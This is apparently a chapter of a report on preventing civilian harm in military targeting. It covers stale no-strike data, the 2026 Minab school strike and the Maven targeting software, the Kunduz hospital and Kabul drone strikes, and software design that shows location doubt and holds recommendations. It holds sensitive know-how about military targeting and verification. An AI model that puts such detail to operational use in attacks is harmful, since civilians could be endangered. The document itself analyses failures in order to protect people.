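An analyst with an internet connection can make these checks. The school in Minab, for example, had a public presence online. Outsiders already use such material after strikes, as in Bellingcat's *Could Coalition Airstrikes Have Hit Medical Facilities in Syria?* (2020), and a military can use it beforehand.

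The main objection to using public data is that an enemy could label an arms depot as a school. Software can limit the damage by using public data to place a hold but never to lift one. An analyst might then lose some time checking a false label, but ignoring a true one could kill children. An enemy might still add thousands of false labels to overwhelm the reviewers, so they should first check entries that predate the conflict and have several unrelated contributors. Agreement between websites is weaker evidence than it seems, because they often copy from each other. The software should also search a downloaded copy of the data for the whole region, since looking up a single address on a public website could reveal the military's interest in it.

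### The digital emblem

Painted markings have limits, as the convoy's logos showed, and the ICRC is developing a digital emblem, a machine-readable counterpart to the red cross, red crescent and red crystal. The emblem is meant to help military hackers recognise and avoid protected computer systems, such as a hospital's servers, not to put hospitals on a targeting map. In a design from the Swiss university ETH Zurich, the protected system carries a digitally signed statement. Anyone can verify it without revealing that they are considering an attack, which matters because few militaries would use a check that alerted the enemy.

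In 2026 the emblem is still being developed. The International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, which includes states, encouraged the work in October 2024, and engineers are developing technical standards at the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body behind many of the internet's protocols. States would still have to settle the emblem's legal status, for instance by amending Additional Protocol I's annex on identification. The designers also face the same problem as the Syrian aid groups, because a label that helps a careful attacker avoid a hospital could help a malicious one find it. The emblem would only signal protection that the law already gives, so a system without one could still belong to a hospital.

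## Checking the age of the information: the Minab school strike

Target lists and no-strike lists describe a place as it was when someone last looked at it. It can be hard to tell how long ago that was, because the date on a target record may refer to any of several events.

### Which date counts

In an invented example, a record lists a site as a barracks because an analyst studied images of it in 2015 and concluded that soldiers lived there. The record also contains an image from 2019, which nobody has compared with the earlier ones. In 2025 a clerk corrected the spelling of the town's name, and a supervisor reapproved the record. In 2026, software that checks only the date of the last edit will treat the record as one year old, although the latest image is seven years old and the last analysis is eleven.

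Each record should therefore carry separate dates for the last image, the last analysis and the last edit. The information is only as recent as the newest observation that somebody has used to work out what the building is for. Approving a record again doesn't update it, because the reviewer has looked at the entry and not at the place. Similarly, a report written in 2026 from a 2019 image describes the site as it was in 2019.

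A former senior defence official quoted in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* said that specialised analysts designate a building as a target years in advance, and that nobody may review it again until commanders consider a strike. The first thorough check in years may therefore come when staff have the least time to do it.

### How quickly records go stale

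Suppose a share *c* of sites change use each year and every site is equally likely to change. After *t* years, the share of stale records is 1 − (1 − *c*)ᵗ.

| Age of the evidence | Stale if 1% change each year | Stale if 2% change | Stale if 5% change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| 1 year | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 7 years | 7% | 13% | 30% |
| 10 years | 10% | 18% | 40% |

At an illustrative rate of 2% a year, about 13% of seven-year-old records are stale, or about 130 in a list of 1,000 such records. Not all of those sites will be civilian, since a barracks may have become a depot or an empty lot. Keeping the stale share below 1% at this rate requires evidence less than six months old.

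Real sites change at different rates. A missile silo rarely becomes anything else, whereas a building on the edge of a base in a growing town could easily become a school. A force could estimate what share of its old records are stale by re-examining a random sample. If 13% are stale, a sample of 200 will usually contain 17 to 36 stale ones, which is precise enough to show whether the problem is serious.

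A fresh image won't reveal every stale record, because some changes of use can't be seen from above. If analysts re-examine all 1,000 records and notice four in five of the changes, they will find about 106 of the 132 stale records and miss 26. About 3% of the records that pass will still be stale.

The positions of people and vehicles go out of date in minutes. Someone walking at 5 km/h covers about 800 metres in ten minutes, so ten minutes after a fix they could be anywhere in an area of roughly 2.2 square kilometres. A car at 50 km/h could be 8 kilometres away. The age of a fix must be measured from when the sensor made the observation, not from when the message reached the map. If a phone fix takes eight minutes to arrive and the map shows it as two minutes old when it is actually ten, the software will allow for about 170 metres of walking instead of 800.

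### The site in Minab from 2013 to 2025

US missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026. The school stood next to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. Nearly all the evidence about the cause comes from unnamed officials who spoke to reporters. The fullest accounts are a Bloomberg investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), and a series of reports by CNN. Many other articles repeat these accounts and so don't independently confirm them.

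Satellite images from 2013 show the school building inside the base. By 2016 a fence separated it from the rest of the compound and it had its own entrance, according to CNN's review of the images, as summarised by Common Dreams. The Los Angeles Times article says the walls and entrances appear to have been complete by 2017. The 2016 and 2017 dates may refer to different stages of the same work.

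The New York Times, quoted in The New American's *U.S. Probe*, found that the watchtowers near the building were gone, the school had three public entrances, and its walls were now blue and pink. An image from 2018 shows a football pitch, play markings and rows for assembly.

In 2019 a US intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a system that wasn't linked to the main target database. According to The Decoder, at least two intelligence databases have never been linked to it. Staff also reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database. Public accounts don't explain what those reviews involved. The reviewers may have looked only at the entry, as the supervisor did with the invented barracks record.

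The Decoder also cites The New York Times for the claim that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the fence, separate entrance and painted pitch were already in place, and an analyst who looked closely at it should have had serious doubts. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that, according to CNN's sources, much of the intelligence on the war's opening targets was more than ten years old. Both figures can be right if the image was from 2019 but the building was judged to be military before 2016. In that case, a newer image would have helped only if somebody had used it to reconsider that judgement.

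More recent images existed. According to CNN's review, one from December 2025 shows dozens of people in the school's courtyard.

### How the school became a first-day target

In the final days of February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault, which left less time to finalise targets. Central Command wanted to hit the IRGC's navy early, and the target database still classified the school as an IRGC facility. Staff fed the record into Maven along with other potential targets, and the school came out as one of the recommended targets for the first day. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told Bloomberg that Maven cut much of the work on target lists from hours to several minutes. People briefed on the investigation told The New York Times (2026) that officers at Central Command then created the coordinates from outdated data that the Defense Intelligence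 Agency had provided.

The Pentagon's target-development platform had built-in alerts for records that needed fresh verification. CNN reported on 7 July that senior commanders received these warnings and approved the strikes anyway. *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence*, a later CNN article by Cohen, reported that two of CNN's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency". One source called the data behind the strike "obviously old info".

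Aydogan writes that before the war, analysts updated the records for mobile and higher-threat sites first, which left fixed sites largely unverified. This order protects US forces and avoids wasting missiles on launchers that have moved. It does much less to protect civilians, because a strike based on an out-of-date record for a fixed site would still hit a building, and there may be people in it.

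No member of the Pentagon's civilian harm mitigation teams reviewed the site. These teams map the civilian surroundings of a target, estimate how many civilians are present and suggest less dangerous ways to attack. The Biden administration had built them up after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later cut several of the teams by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people in all, and Central Command's team fell from ten to one. Their review had become routine, though it was never mandatory. The officials told Bloomberg that the reasons the site wasn't reviewed included the cuts and a decision to leave the team out of planning and operations.

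Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag out-of-date or inconsistent intelligence. Bloomberg could not establish why they expected this. Palantir denies responsibility for the data in the system and for finding flaws in the intelligence, and says nothing shows that its software caused the error. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data. They added that users of such tools often form their own understanding of what the software does, which can differ from the contract.

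Palantir may well be right about the contract, but that doesn't help an officer who believes the software has already checked a record. A company that supplies targeting software should tell users plainly which checks the software doesn't make. After the strike, Palantir added a review of the underlying intelligence to Maven, according to a person familiar with the matter, so the check was evidently possible.

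The Bloomberg and CNN accounts appear to conflict. CNN reported that alerts appeared and commanders bypassed them, while Bloomberg reported that staff relied on Maven for warnings it didn't give. Both could be true if the alerts reached senior commanders through the target-development platform while staff lower down worked mainly in Maven. But neither account establishes who was looking at which system, which matters for both the cause of the strike and the legal responsibility for it.

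### The strike and its victims

The missiles hit between 10.30 and 11.30 a.m. local time on a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026), an article on an activist site, relays the findings of the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran. The mission counted seven detonation points across the school and the base. Two munitions struck the school a short time apart, the first on the lower floor and the second on the upper floor, where children had moved. Weapons specialists identified the munition as a Tomahawk, a long-range US cruise missile.

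The mission concluded that the missiles were aimed at the school building and had not strayed from another target. Human Rights Watch came to a similar view. Its director of crisis advocacy told The American Prospect (2026) that every building in the complex and the school next door seemed to have been hit in a similar way. This suggests that planners treated the school as one more building on the base. The location error was probably small, and the CE90 would not have revealed the problem.

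Minab's prosecutor put the death toll at 156, while independent investigators counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*. Fifteen of the children were six years old. Shalev's breakdown of the prosecutor's figure (120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver and a pharmacy technician) adds up to 155, one short of the total.

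Other figures are higher. Cohen writes that Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed, a total of 182. In March, Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported at least 165 civilian deaths. Stewart and Zengerle (2026) write that Iranian officials still put the toll above 175 in May. The counts of 156 and 157 look the most reliable because they include details of the victims and almost agree, although both may draw on the same lists of names.

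### The unpublished investigation

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the US military was probably responsible for the strike, according to the officials who spoke to Bloomberg. Reuters reported on 5 March that an initial internal review had found US forces likely responsible (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). President Trump had at first blamed Iran.

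The Pentagon then gave the investigation to a general from outside Central Command. Lawmakers say he submitted a first version in April and that Central Command has held it since. On 19 May Adm. Cooper told Congress that the investigation was complex because the school was on an active cruise missile base, but nearly finished. A US official later told CNN that it was delayed because investigators needed to look further into failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes.

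By early July, nobody had ordered the standard review of the intelligence either, CNN's sources said. The military usually assesses the damage from a notable strike in three stages. The first two, which cover basic questions such as whether the weapon hit its intended target, were complete within a week. The review is the third stage, in which analysts, typically at the Defense Intelligence Agency, go through all the relevant imagery and other intelligence.

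One source accused the Pentagon of damage control. A year earlier, the agency's third-stage review of US strikes on Iranian nuclear sites had contradicted Trump's claim that they had "obliterated" Iran's capabilities, and the agency's director later lost his job. The US official, however, said the outside investigation replaced the third stage because the agencies involved in the strike shouldn't examine their own work.

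The official has a point, because the Defense Intelligence Agency supplied the outdated data and would have been reviewing its own mistake. But the same reasoning counts against leaving the report with Central Command, which carried out the strike. According to CNN's sources, Central Command lets only a handful of officers see what investigators learned from their interviews, though commanders who were still striking Iran could have used it to avoid similar errors.

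According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, Pentagon officials intended in October to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, but had not made a final decision. Members of Congress have proposed legislation to force its release. On 22 November, 72news.ru (2026), a Russian outlet citing The Atlantic, reported that the Pentagon had still not said what caused the strike. Readers therefore can't yet compare the officials' accounts with an official finding, and some of those officials may have reasons to blame the software, the commanders or the staffing cuts.

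### Which check would have stopped the strike

Correcting the record would have been the surest protection, because a building listed as a school in the target database should not have reached the list of recommended targets. A link between the two systems might not have led to that correction. The officials said the analyst's remarks were about modifications to the site, and it isn't clear whether the analyst called it a school. Staff had also reviewed the building several times without changing its entry, so they might not have acted on the remarks either.

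US target data was also out of date long before the current software or the staffing cuts. The Decoder reports that target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old. Bad records can stay in a database for years without leading to any deaths, so this history explains why the error existed but not why nobody caught it in February 2026.

Acting on the alerts would probably have caught the error. To verify the record again, an analyst would have needed a recent image and time to study it, and the separate entrance and painted pitch were clear enough in satellite images for journalists to find them. The alerts also reached people with the authority to take a target off the list, which the 2019 remarks never did.

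Planners had a military reason to move quickly, since a naval headquarters is a more valuable target on the first morning than a day later, when its staff may have left. But they could have checked the most valuable sites first and postponed strikes on any site whose record had an unresolved alert.

Much of the data was so old that nearly every record might have carried an alert. Postponing all of those targets might then have meant postponing the attack. But the United States was choosing when to start the war, and commanders could have begun with the sites whose records analysts had already updated.

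Overreliance on AI is a weaker explanation for the original error, because the classification was wrong before it entered Maven. Staff using paper maps and the same database would have had the same wrong classification. In the Asser Institute discussion, contributors considered human error the key factor and Claude an unlikely primary cause, based on New York Times reporting that the attack did not necessarily involve Maven's Claude-powered functions. Their view of Claude seems fair, but it does not cover the rest of Maven.

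Maven could still have contributed in two ways. It let people assemble a list faster than they could check the entries, and some staff thought it was checking the entries for them. If they had known it wasn't, a few might have looked at the images themselves, though they may not have had time.

The effect of the staffing cuts is harder to judge. A proper map of the civilian surroundings would very likely have included a school with painted walls and a public presence online, but Bloomberg reports that it's unclear whether such a review would have been enough to raise questions about the site. With a list of 1,000 targets, Central Command's old team of ten would have had 100 each, and could have missed the school unless it gave priority to old records of sites in towns. One person had almost no chance of covering the list, and because the team was kept out of planning, a larger one might not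 have seen the record either.

If CNN's account of the alerts is right, haste is the best single explanation for why the error was not caught. The old classification put the school in danger, but commanders reportedly had a warning about the data and a way to act on it. If the Pentagon's report shows that this record had no alert, or that the alert never reached anyone who could remove the target, the unconnected databases and the misplaced trust in Maven will look more important.

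### Legal assessments

Every outside assessment discussed here criticises the United States for taking too little care before the strike. The assessments differ mainly on how much those responsible knew.

Human Rights Watch made the narrowest claim. It argued in *Iran* (2026), published on 12 March, that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. Such a failure breaches the duty to verify, regardless of what anyone believed about the building. An Amnesty International official went further, saying in remarks carried by Common Dreams that a failure to identify the school would indicate gross negligence and a serious violation of the law of war. The International Commission of Jurists (2026), a group of judges and lawyers, called the attack unlawful and wanted it investigated as a potential war crime.

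The UN mission's September 2026 report reached the strongest conclusion, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The investigators interviewed 73 people and examined satellite images, videos and photographs, according to The Times of Israel's *UN mission*. They found that the school had been open since 2016, that a wall separated it from the base, and that murals, signs and playgrounds identified it as a school. They found no evidence of military use.

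The term "indiscriminate" covers this attack, even though the attackers aimed at a particular building, because a working school isn't a military objective. The mission found that the attackers acted recklessly, aware of a "substantial risk" that they would strike a civilian object. It did not find that they knew the building was a school. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, writes that the United States intentionally targeted the school building, which is accurate only in the sense that the missiles hit the building they were meant to hit.

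The finding of recklessness is the most open to challenge. The murals and playgrounds show that the United States could have discovered the school, which supports a charge of negligence. But recklessness requires that somebody knew of the risk, and the fact that the murals were visible doesn't prove that anyone looked at them. The alerts that CNN described would be much better evidence if the commanders who approved the strike had read them.

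It is also unclear whether a general warning is enough, because a commander might know that a list contains old data without having any reason to suspect this building. Suppose that 13% of seven-year-old records are stale, and that one in ten of the stale ones describes a building now in civilian use. A list of 100 seven-year-old records would then have about a 73% chance of including at least one civilian building. Someone who approved the whole list would be taking that risk, but the risk for each building would be only about 1.3%, and lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether that is "substantial". The risk was probably higher for a building that a fence had separated from its base, but only for someone who knew about the fence.

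The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters report, adds that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The longer account in The Times of Israel doesn't mention this claim, which fits poorly with the officials' description of an old entry that nobody corrected. If the claim is true, planners also failed to verify the intelligence about the commander, and the out-of-date database entry explains less of what went wrong.

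"Reasonable grounds to believe" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal court requires, and a fact-finding mission can't bring charges. Courts can use its findings, but the United States is not a member of the International Criminal Court. The mission also called on the United States to compensate the victims in full, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026).

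The US government has not answered the findings in detail. The Pentagon declined to comment on the UN report and said its own investigation was continuing. A White House spokeswoman dismissed the Human Rights Council, the UN body that set up the mission, and said Iran was the only party to the conflict that had committed war crimes. An administration official told Bloomberg that the United States does not target civilians, which responds to an accusation of deliberate attack but not to the mission's charge of recklessness.

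### The argument from honest mistake

Trump said in June that nobody had purposefully attacked a girls' school. In July he told Fox News that old intelligence or a mistake might have been responsible, but doubted there could ever be a conclusive report. He also suggested, without evidence, that images of missile fragments at the site might be AI-generated.

A more careful argument is that the strike was an honest mistake. The officers who created the coordinates used data from their own intelligence agency, which described the building as part of the base next door. They were working quickly on the eve of a war and couldn't inspect every site themselves. Under the US view, a reasonable belief held in good faith is enough, so an officer who trusted an official record may not have broken any rule.

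This could well be right for a junior officer who received the record without an alert and had no reason to doubt it. It is much less convincing for a senior commander who read a warning that the intelligence needed a fresh review. That commander may have believed the building was military, but knew that the evidence was poor and that there was a way to check. Adil Haque, a law professor at Rutgers, called the decision to proceed with such old intelligence "inexcusable", according to Common Dreams.

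The argument is weakest as a defence of the state, because whether it was reasonable to believe the record depends on everything the United States could feasibly have done to verify it. The United States had a decade of images, an analyst's remarks from 2019, and a system that warned of old data. The state had all of this information, although its division between offices may excuse individuals who saw only part of it.

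For individuals, the answer to the legal question depends largely on who read the alerts and what they learned from them. Investigators have interviewed service members involved in the strike, so the Pentagon may already know this.

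## Confirming the location with an independent source

Correcting a wrong record, like the one for the school in Minab, requires information from outside it. A second source confirms a location only if it could have contradicted the first. It must also be recent enough to matter and bear on the point in doubt.

| What is in doubt | A check that could contradict the record | A check that adds little |
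|---|---|---|
| Position | A new measurement from different imagery | A second map that copied the first one's coordinates |
| Identity | A local register, or a resident who names the building without a hint | A view of "a walled compound with several buildings" |
| Present use | Recent images of who comes and goes | A new image of the same roof |

A source that answers one of these questions may not help with another. A recent, high-resolution satellite image can show that the Station Road coordinates fall on a roof, but it probably can't show whether the people inside are mechanics or nurses.

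### Several reports of one observation

In circular reporting, several documents repeat one observation and a reader mistakes them for separate sources. Suppose an informant tells an intelligence agency about a depot on Station Road. The agency writes a report, an allied service summarises it without naming the origin, and a language model combines both in a briefing. The analyst now has three documents that all depend on one informant. If the analyst then updates the target database, the next person to search it will find a fourth record of the same observation.

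Suppose three checks each miss one wrong location in ten. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same wrong location only one time in a thousand (0.1³). If all three use the same record, they miss it one time in ten, because the second and third checks catch nothing that the first one missed.

Real checks are usually only partly independent. Suppose three checks each miss one error in ten, and a shared fault, such as an old map that they all use, makes all three fail in 5% of cases. If they are otherwise independent, together they miss about one error in 20, which is 50 times the rate of one in 1,000 for fully independent checks. A fourth check that uses the same map would barely help.

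Sources other than documents can also share faults. Two cameras on one aircraft depend on the same estimate of the aircraft's position. Two language models that read the same record will probably both repeat any mistake in it, and a second analyst who knows the first one's conclusion is likely to lean towards it.

Analysts should therefore count original observations rather than the documents that repeat them. Each report needs an identifier for the original observation. Agencies have good reasons to hide their informants, but a random number assigned to each informant would show that two reports share one without revealing who it is. Software can also look for signs of copying, such as the same misspelling or coordinates that agree to the last decimal place. A report that nobody can trace to its origin shouldn't count as a separate source.

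### The hospital in Kunduz

On 3 October 2015 a US gunship fired 211 rounds at a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The crew had the correct coordinates for their intended target, a different building, and the hospital had been on the no-strike list for almost a year. The most detailed account is US Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016), by officers from outside Afghanistan. Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity that ran the hospital, had already released its own review (MSF, 2015), which describes the night from inside the building.

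The Taliban had captured Kunduz five days earlier. US special forces and Afghan troops had fought their way back in and were holding a police compound. On 29 September the charity emailed the hospital's coordinates to US and Afghan authorities, and US officials confirmed receiving them. The investigators found that the coordinates had reached at least 35 people by email before the attack.

An Afghan unit was planning to clear a government intelligence building that its commanders believed the Taliban controlled. The building was out of sight of the US position, about 500 metres away, and about 400 metres from the hospital. The US ground commander got the building's coordinates from his Afghan partners and passed them to the gunship through an air controller.

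The gunship had taken off 69 minutes early, without the usual briefing or any chart of protected sites. Headquarters emailed the hospital's location to the crew, but the message had not arrived when the aircraft's communications system failed, and nobody checked. Spokane Public Radio's *Attack on MSF Hospital a Tragic but Avoidable Accident, Pentagon Finds* (2015) reports that the crew then moved to an orbit about eight miles from the target to avoid a threat from the ground. At that distance the targeting system was less accurate, and the correct coordinates led the camera to an open field 329 metres from the intended building.

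The camera operator looked for a more plausible target and found a large compound, which was the hospital, about 300 metres from the field. A colleague then changed the target's position in the fire control system to that of the compound. The position in the system now matched the camera's view only because it had come from the camera.

The navigator asked the controller whether the large compound was the right one. The controller said yes 15 seconds later, after the commander had consulted the Afghans. But the crew had not read out the compound's coordinates, so the people answering had no way to know which compound the navigator meant.

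The crew had a much better chance to confirm the location when the aircraft moved directly over the city, where its sensors were more accurate. The operator entered the original coordinates again, and this time the camera pointed at the real target. He told the crew that he wanted to be "100% sure that this is the correct compound" before they declared anyone hostile. The navigator replied "Copy" but never passed the new result to the controller. Instead, he told the controller that the coordinates led to an open field, which had been true only from the distant orbit, and asked for a description.

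The controller described an outer wall, several buildings inside it and an arched gate, which he then said was on the north side. The investigators note in a footnote that the wall and buildings would fit many Afghan compounds. The gate was a better test, but it matched the hospital, which had a covered gate on its north side. The intended target had a vehicle gate only on its south side. One crew member later wrote that after this description "we knew with 100% certainty" that they had the right compound.

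By then the crew had coordinates for one building and a description that fitted another, both from the same Afghan partners, so at least one had to be wrong. The attack should have waited until somebody explained the discrepancy, but the crew relied on the description and discarded the coordinates.

Before firing, the navigator asked the controller to confirm that the target was the T-shaped building in the centre. The controller, who had never seen the building, said that it was. The investigators criticised the navigator's leading questions, which let the controller agree without adding any information. For more than an hour, only the crew had known the coordinates of the place they were watching. They radioed the coordinates to headquarters at 2.07 a.m., but nobody there plotted them, and the crew opened fire a minute later.

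The charity reached the US-led mission by phone at 2.19. A special operations headquarters, assuming that the crew were firing at something else, then asked them whether their fire was affecting the trauma centre "to the south". The crew answered that all the effects were around the T-shaped building. An officer checked the hospital's position with the charity and realised at 2.33 that the crew were firing at the hospital. The firing stopped about five minutes later.

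The hospital had 105 patients that night and was one of the few buildings in the city with full electric light. Staff reported no fighting nearby. The charity estimates that the attack lasted about an hour, twice the US figure. The investigators counted at least 30 dead, and MSF (2016) later put the death toll at 42.

CENTCOM's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* notes that the crew had no ready access to the no-strike list, and that the building had no red cross or similar symbol that they could easily see at night. Two of the charity's flags were on the roof. The investigators still thought the crew should have radioed headquarters for the list once their own system had failed. Reading the compound's coordinates to anyone who had the list would also have been enough.

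### The white Corolla in Kabul

In the Kabul strike of 29 August 2021, the doubt was about the target's identity. A US team followed a white Toyota Corolla by drone for eight hours, then fired a missile that killed ten civilians, including seven children and the driver, an aid worker named Zemari Ahmadi.

Three days earlier, a bomber had killed 13 US service members and many Afghans at the airport. In the 36 hours before the strike, commanders received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about further attacks, some of them conflicting. One recurring item was that ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, would use a white Corolla. CENTCOM's briefing transcript, *General Kenneth F. McKenzie Jr. Commander of U.S. Central Command* (2021), describes the car's stops that day. The men in the car collected a bag from a compound that the military linked to ISIS-K. They then drove to an office,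 where they unloaded bags and jugs, and later loaded the boot with items that the team took for explosives.

According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Air Force inspector general told reporters that the bag mattered to the team because the airport bomber had also used a computer bag. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* calls it hard to fathom how anyone could treat a common car, a bag and some water containers as definite confirmation of a threat.

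Such details are weak evidence. An observation supports a belief only to the extent that it is more likely if the belief is true than if it is false. If 90% of bombers' cars and 60% of aid workers' cars would be carrying containers, seeing containers multiplies the odds that a car is a bomber's by 1.5. Six independent observations of that strength would multiply the odds by about 11, which would raise a probability of 1% to only about 10%. These observations weren't independent, because an ordinary working day at an aid office explains most of them.

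The inspector general thought the intelligence was probably sound but had been wrongly linked to a particular house and car. McKenzie still maintained that the first compound belonged to ISIS-K and said rockets were launched from there less than a day later. If he is right, the team's mistake was to extend its suspicion from the compound to a visitor.

The office was the best place to test that suspicion. McKenzie said the military "now" knew that the compound included an office of Nutrition and Education International, an aid organisation, so it seems nobody had found this out in the seven hours between the first stop there and the strike. The team might have learned more by finding out who used the building than by watching another hour of video.

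Outsiders can't fully check this account. The inspector general's report is classified, and 66 redacted pages of a separate Central Command inquiry came out only after a lawsuit, according to JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report on failed Afghanistan drone strike* (2023).

### Looking for a contradiction

Both teams looked for matches, which are easy to find when the description fits many places. To look for a contradiction, staff have to write down what they would expect to see if the record were wrong. If a suspected depot might be a clinic, they might expect stretchers, families waiting outside, or lights on all night. They can then search for those signs and ask open questions. "What shape is the main building, and which way does its gate face?" tests what someone knows better than "Is it the T-shaped one?", which encourages them to say yes.

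After the Kabul strike, CBS News reported, the inspector general recommended a "red team", people whose job is to argue against the prevailing interpretation. The idea is sensible, but a red team that sees only the same video can offer only a different opinion about it. It would be more useful if it could request its own information and put a strike on hold.

Some contradictions are more serious than others, so a rule against leaving them unresolved need not block every recommendation, even if some detail always fails to fit. A missing fence could easily be a gap in an old description. But if the coordinates land on another building 400 metres away, a named person should have to explain the discrepancy before the recommendation goes any further.

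Software can catch that kind of contradiction automatically by comparing the position under the camera with the position in the original target record, and imposing a hold if the gap is larger than the combined location error allows. To do this, it needs to keep the original coordinates even after a user moves the target.

### Comparing satellite images automatically

Change-detection software compares two images of a place and marks the differences. It can run on every record months before anyone plans an attack, even if no reviewer has become suspicious.

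Accuracy figures for change-detection software are easy to misread. Developers often report the share of pixels that the software labels correctly. If only 4% of the pixels in a test set have changed, a program that never reports change will score 96%. Buyers should ask instead what share of real changes the software misses and how many of its alerts are false.

The answer also depends on how common changes are. Suppose the software catches 90% of changed sites and wrongly flags 10% of unchanged ones.

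| Changed sites among 1,000 | Found | Missed | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 117 | 13 | 87 | 57% |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 99 | 8% |

The rates in this example are invented. A force would have to measure its own rates in the region where it uses the software, since shadows, crops and snow can look like changes. Reviewers who get eleven false alerts for every real one may well stop reading the alerts carefully.

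Finding no change between two images can also be falsely reassuring. The earlier image has to be the one analysts used to decide what the building was for. The school in Minab had its own fence and entrance by about 2017, so comparing an image from 2019 with one from 2025 might have shown very little change.

Recent images aren't always available. Clouds can hide a town for weeks, and the satellites that photograph most of the world's land every day can't capture details smaller than a few metres across. Governments can also cut off access to images in wartime. In March 2025 the United States temporarily suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images it had been providing through a government service. A large military with its own satellites can often get images another way, but smaller forces, aid groups and journalists may not be able to. If the software can't get a recent image,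 it should record that the check did not happen and keep the hold in place.

### When confirmation fails

If a second source has no information about the location, the doubt remains. When a source contradicts the record, staff should treat that as evidence against the record and return to the original identification, instead of looking for a third source to justify dismissing the second.

In either case, the default is to hold the recommendation. The hold needs an end date as well as a named owner, or someone may eventually clear it just to shorten the queue.

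Staff can also collect new information, provided they keep every result. Suppose each look at a wrong site has a 10% chance of a false match. If analysts keep looking until something matches, they have a 41% chance of getting a false match within five independent looks (1 − 0.9⁵). One match after four failures is poor evidence, and it looks like confirmation only if the failures are left out of the record.

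When a question is too broad, staff can ask a narrower one, such as which building the original observer saw or which entrance the patients use, rather than whether the compound on Station Road is military. They must not apply the answer more widely, because proving that one building is a depot doesn't make the whole compound a military objective.

If nobody has resolved the doubt by the end date, the software should drop the recommendation. The record should stay in the database with the reason attached, so that the same site doesn't return next month as a new suggestion.

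### When troops are under fire

The serious objection to these checks is that they take time, and soldiers under attack may die while they wait. In Kabul the car had stopped about three kilometres from the airport, and McKenzie said it could have reached the boundary in moments.

The feasibility rule takes such pressure into account, but an emergency is not evidence that the target is the right one, and the claim that there is an emergency may also need checking. The ground commander in Kunduz said he believed that enemy fire had pinned down the Afghan convoy near the target. His men had been fighting for almost four days with little rest, and an Afghan partner had told him to "strike now". The convoy was actually about nine kilometres from the target and not under fire. The gunship's crew had been watching it, and the commander could have asked them by radio.

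The investigators said it was unreasonable for him to judge this an emergency. They added that even if he had reasonably believed the convoy was under attack, he would still have been responsible for positively identifying the threat.

The Kabul inquiry, the Air Force Inspector General's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), was more lenient. It found no violation of the law of war and considered the use of self-defence rules understandable, given the information available and the very high threat. That reasoning is fair for the last few minutes but weaker for the eight hours before them, and McKenzie said that this "was not a rushed strike", although he also said there had been no time to study the pattern of life around the target. The inspector general found that a careful review of the video showed a child at the compound two minutes before the launch, but he acknowledged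 that such details are harder to see in real time.

Defensive measures can sometimes give forces time for a check. US forces in Kabul closed the airport gates, which made an attack harder but also kept out people who were trying to leave. Loading the no-strike list before take-off also helps, because the crew can then compare a position with it in seconds. Reading the coordinates under the camera back to the ground is just as quick. There was time for both checks at Kunduz, where the crew had been watching the hospital for most of an hour.

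## Making the software show doubt and withhold a recommendation

Checking a location can protect people only if the result reaches the person who approves the strike. Software can lose information about a location's uncertainty if it drops a field when importing a record. It can also show so many warnings that people stop reading them.

### What every point should carry

The software should store each point with the size of its error, its origin and the date of the observation behind it, and must keep all three attached when it copies, merges or exports the record. If it merges a 2019 record of the Station Road depot with one from 2026, each claim should keep its own date.

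Some programs turn an empty number field into a zero on import. If a missing CE90 becomes zero, the error region shrinks to a dot that overlaps no school, so the record passes the check, while a record with a stated CE90 of 100 metres may fail it. The software should store a missing error as unknown and mark anything it calculates from that error as unknown too.

The software should draw the error region on the map instead of a pin. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Maven, described its display to Democracy Now! as "a map of war with white dots". Maven also outlines schools, hospitals and other no-strike zones in blue, so if it drew error regions, users could see at once where one overlapped a no-strike zone. The true location falls outside a 90% circle one time in ten, so the display should also list protected sites a little way beyond the circle.

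When two records disagree, the user should see both, side by side, with their dates and origins. Software that averages the positions of a depot and a clinic may put the target on the road between them. Newer systems could settle the disagreement before anyone sees it. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) argues that agents built on language models are well suited to combining military data, partly because they can resolve conflicts by querying more sources. This could save a lot of time, but an officer who receives only the agent's answer cannot tell that a record like the 2019 remarks about the Minab school existed. It is fine for the agent to propose an answer as long as both records stay on the screen.

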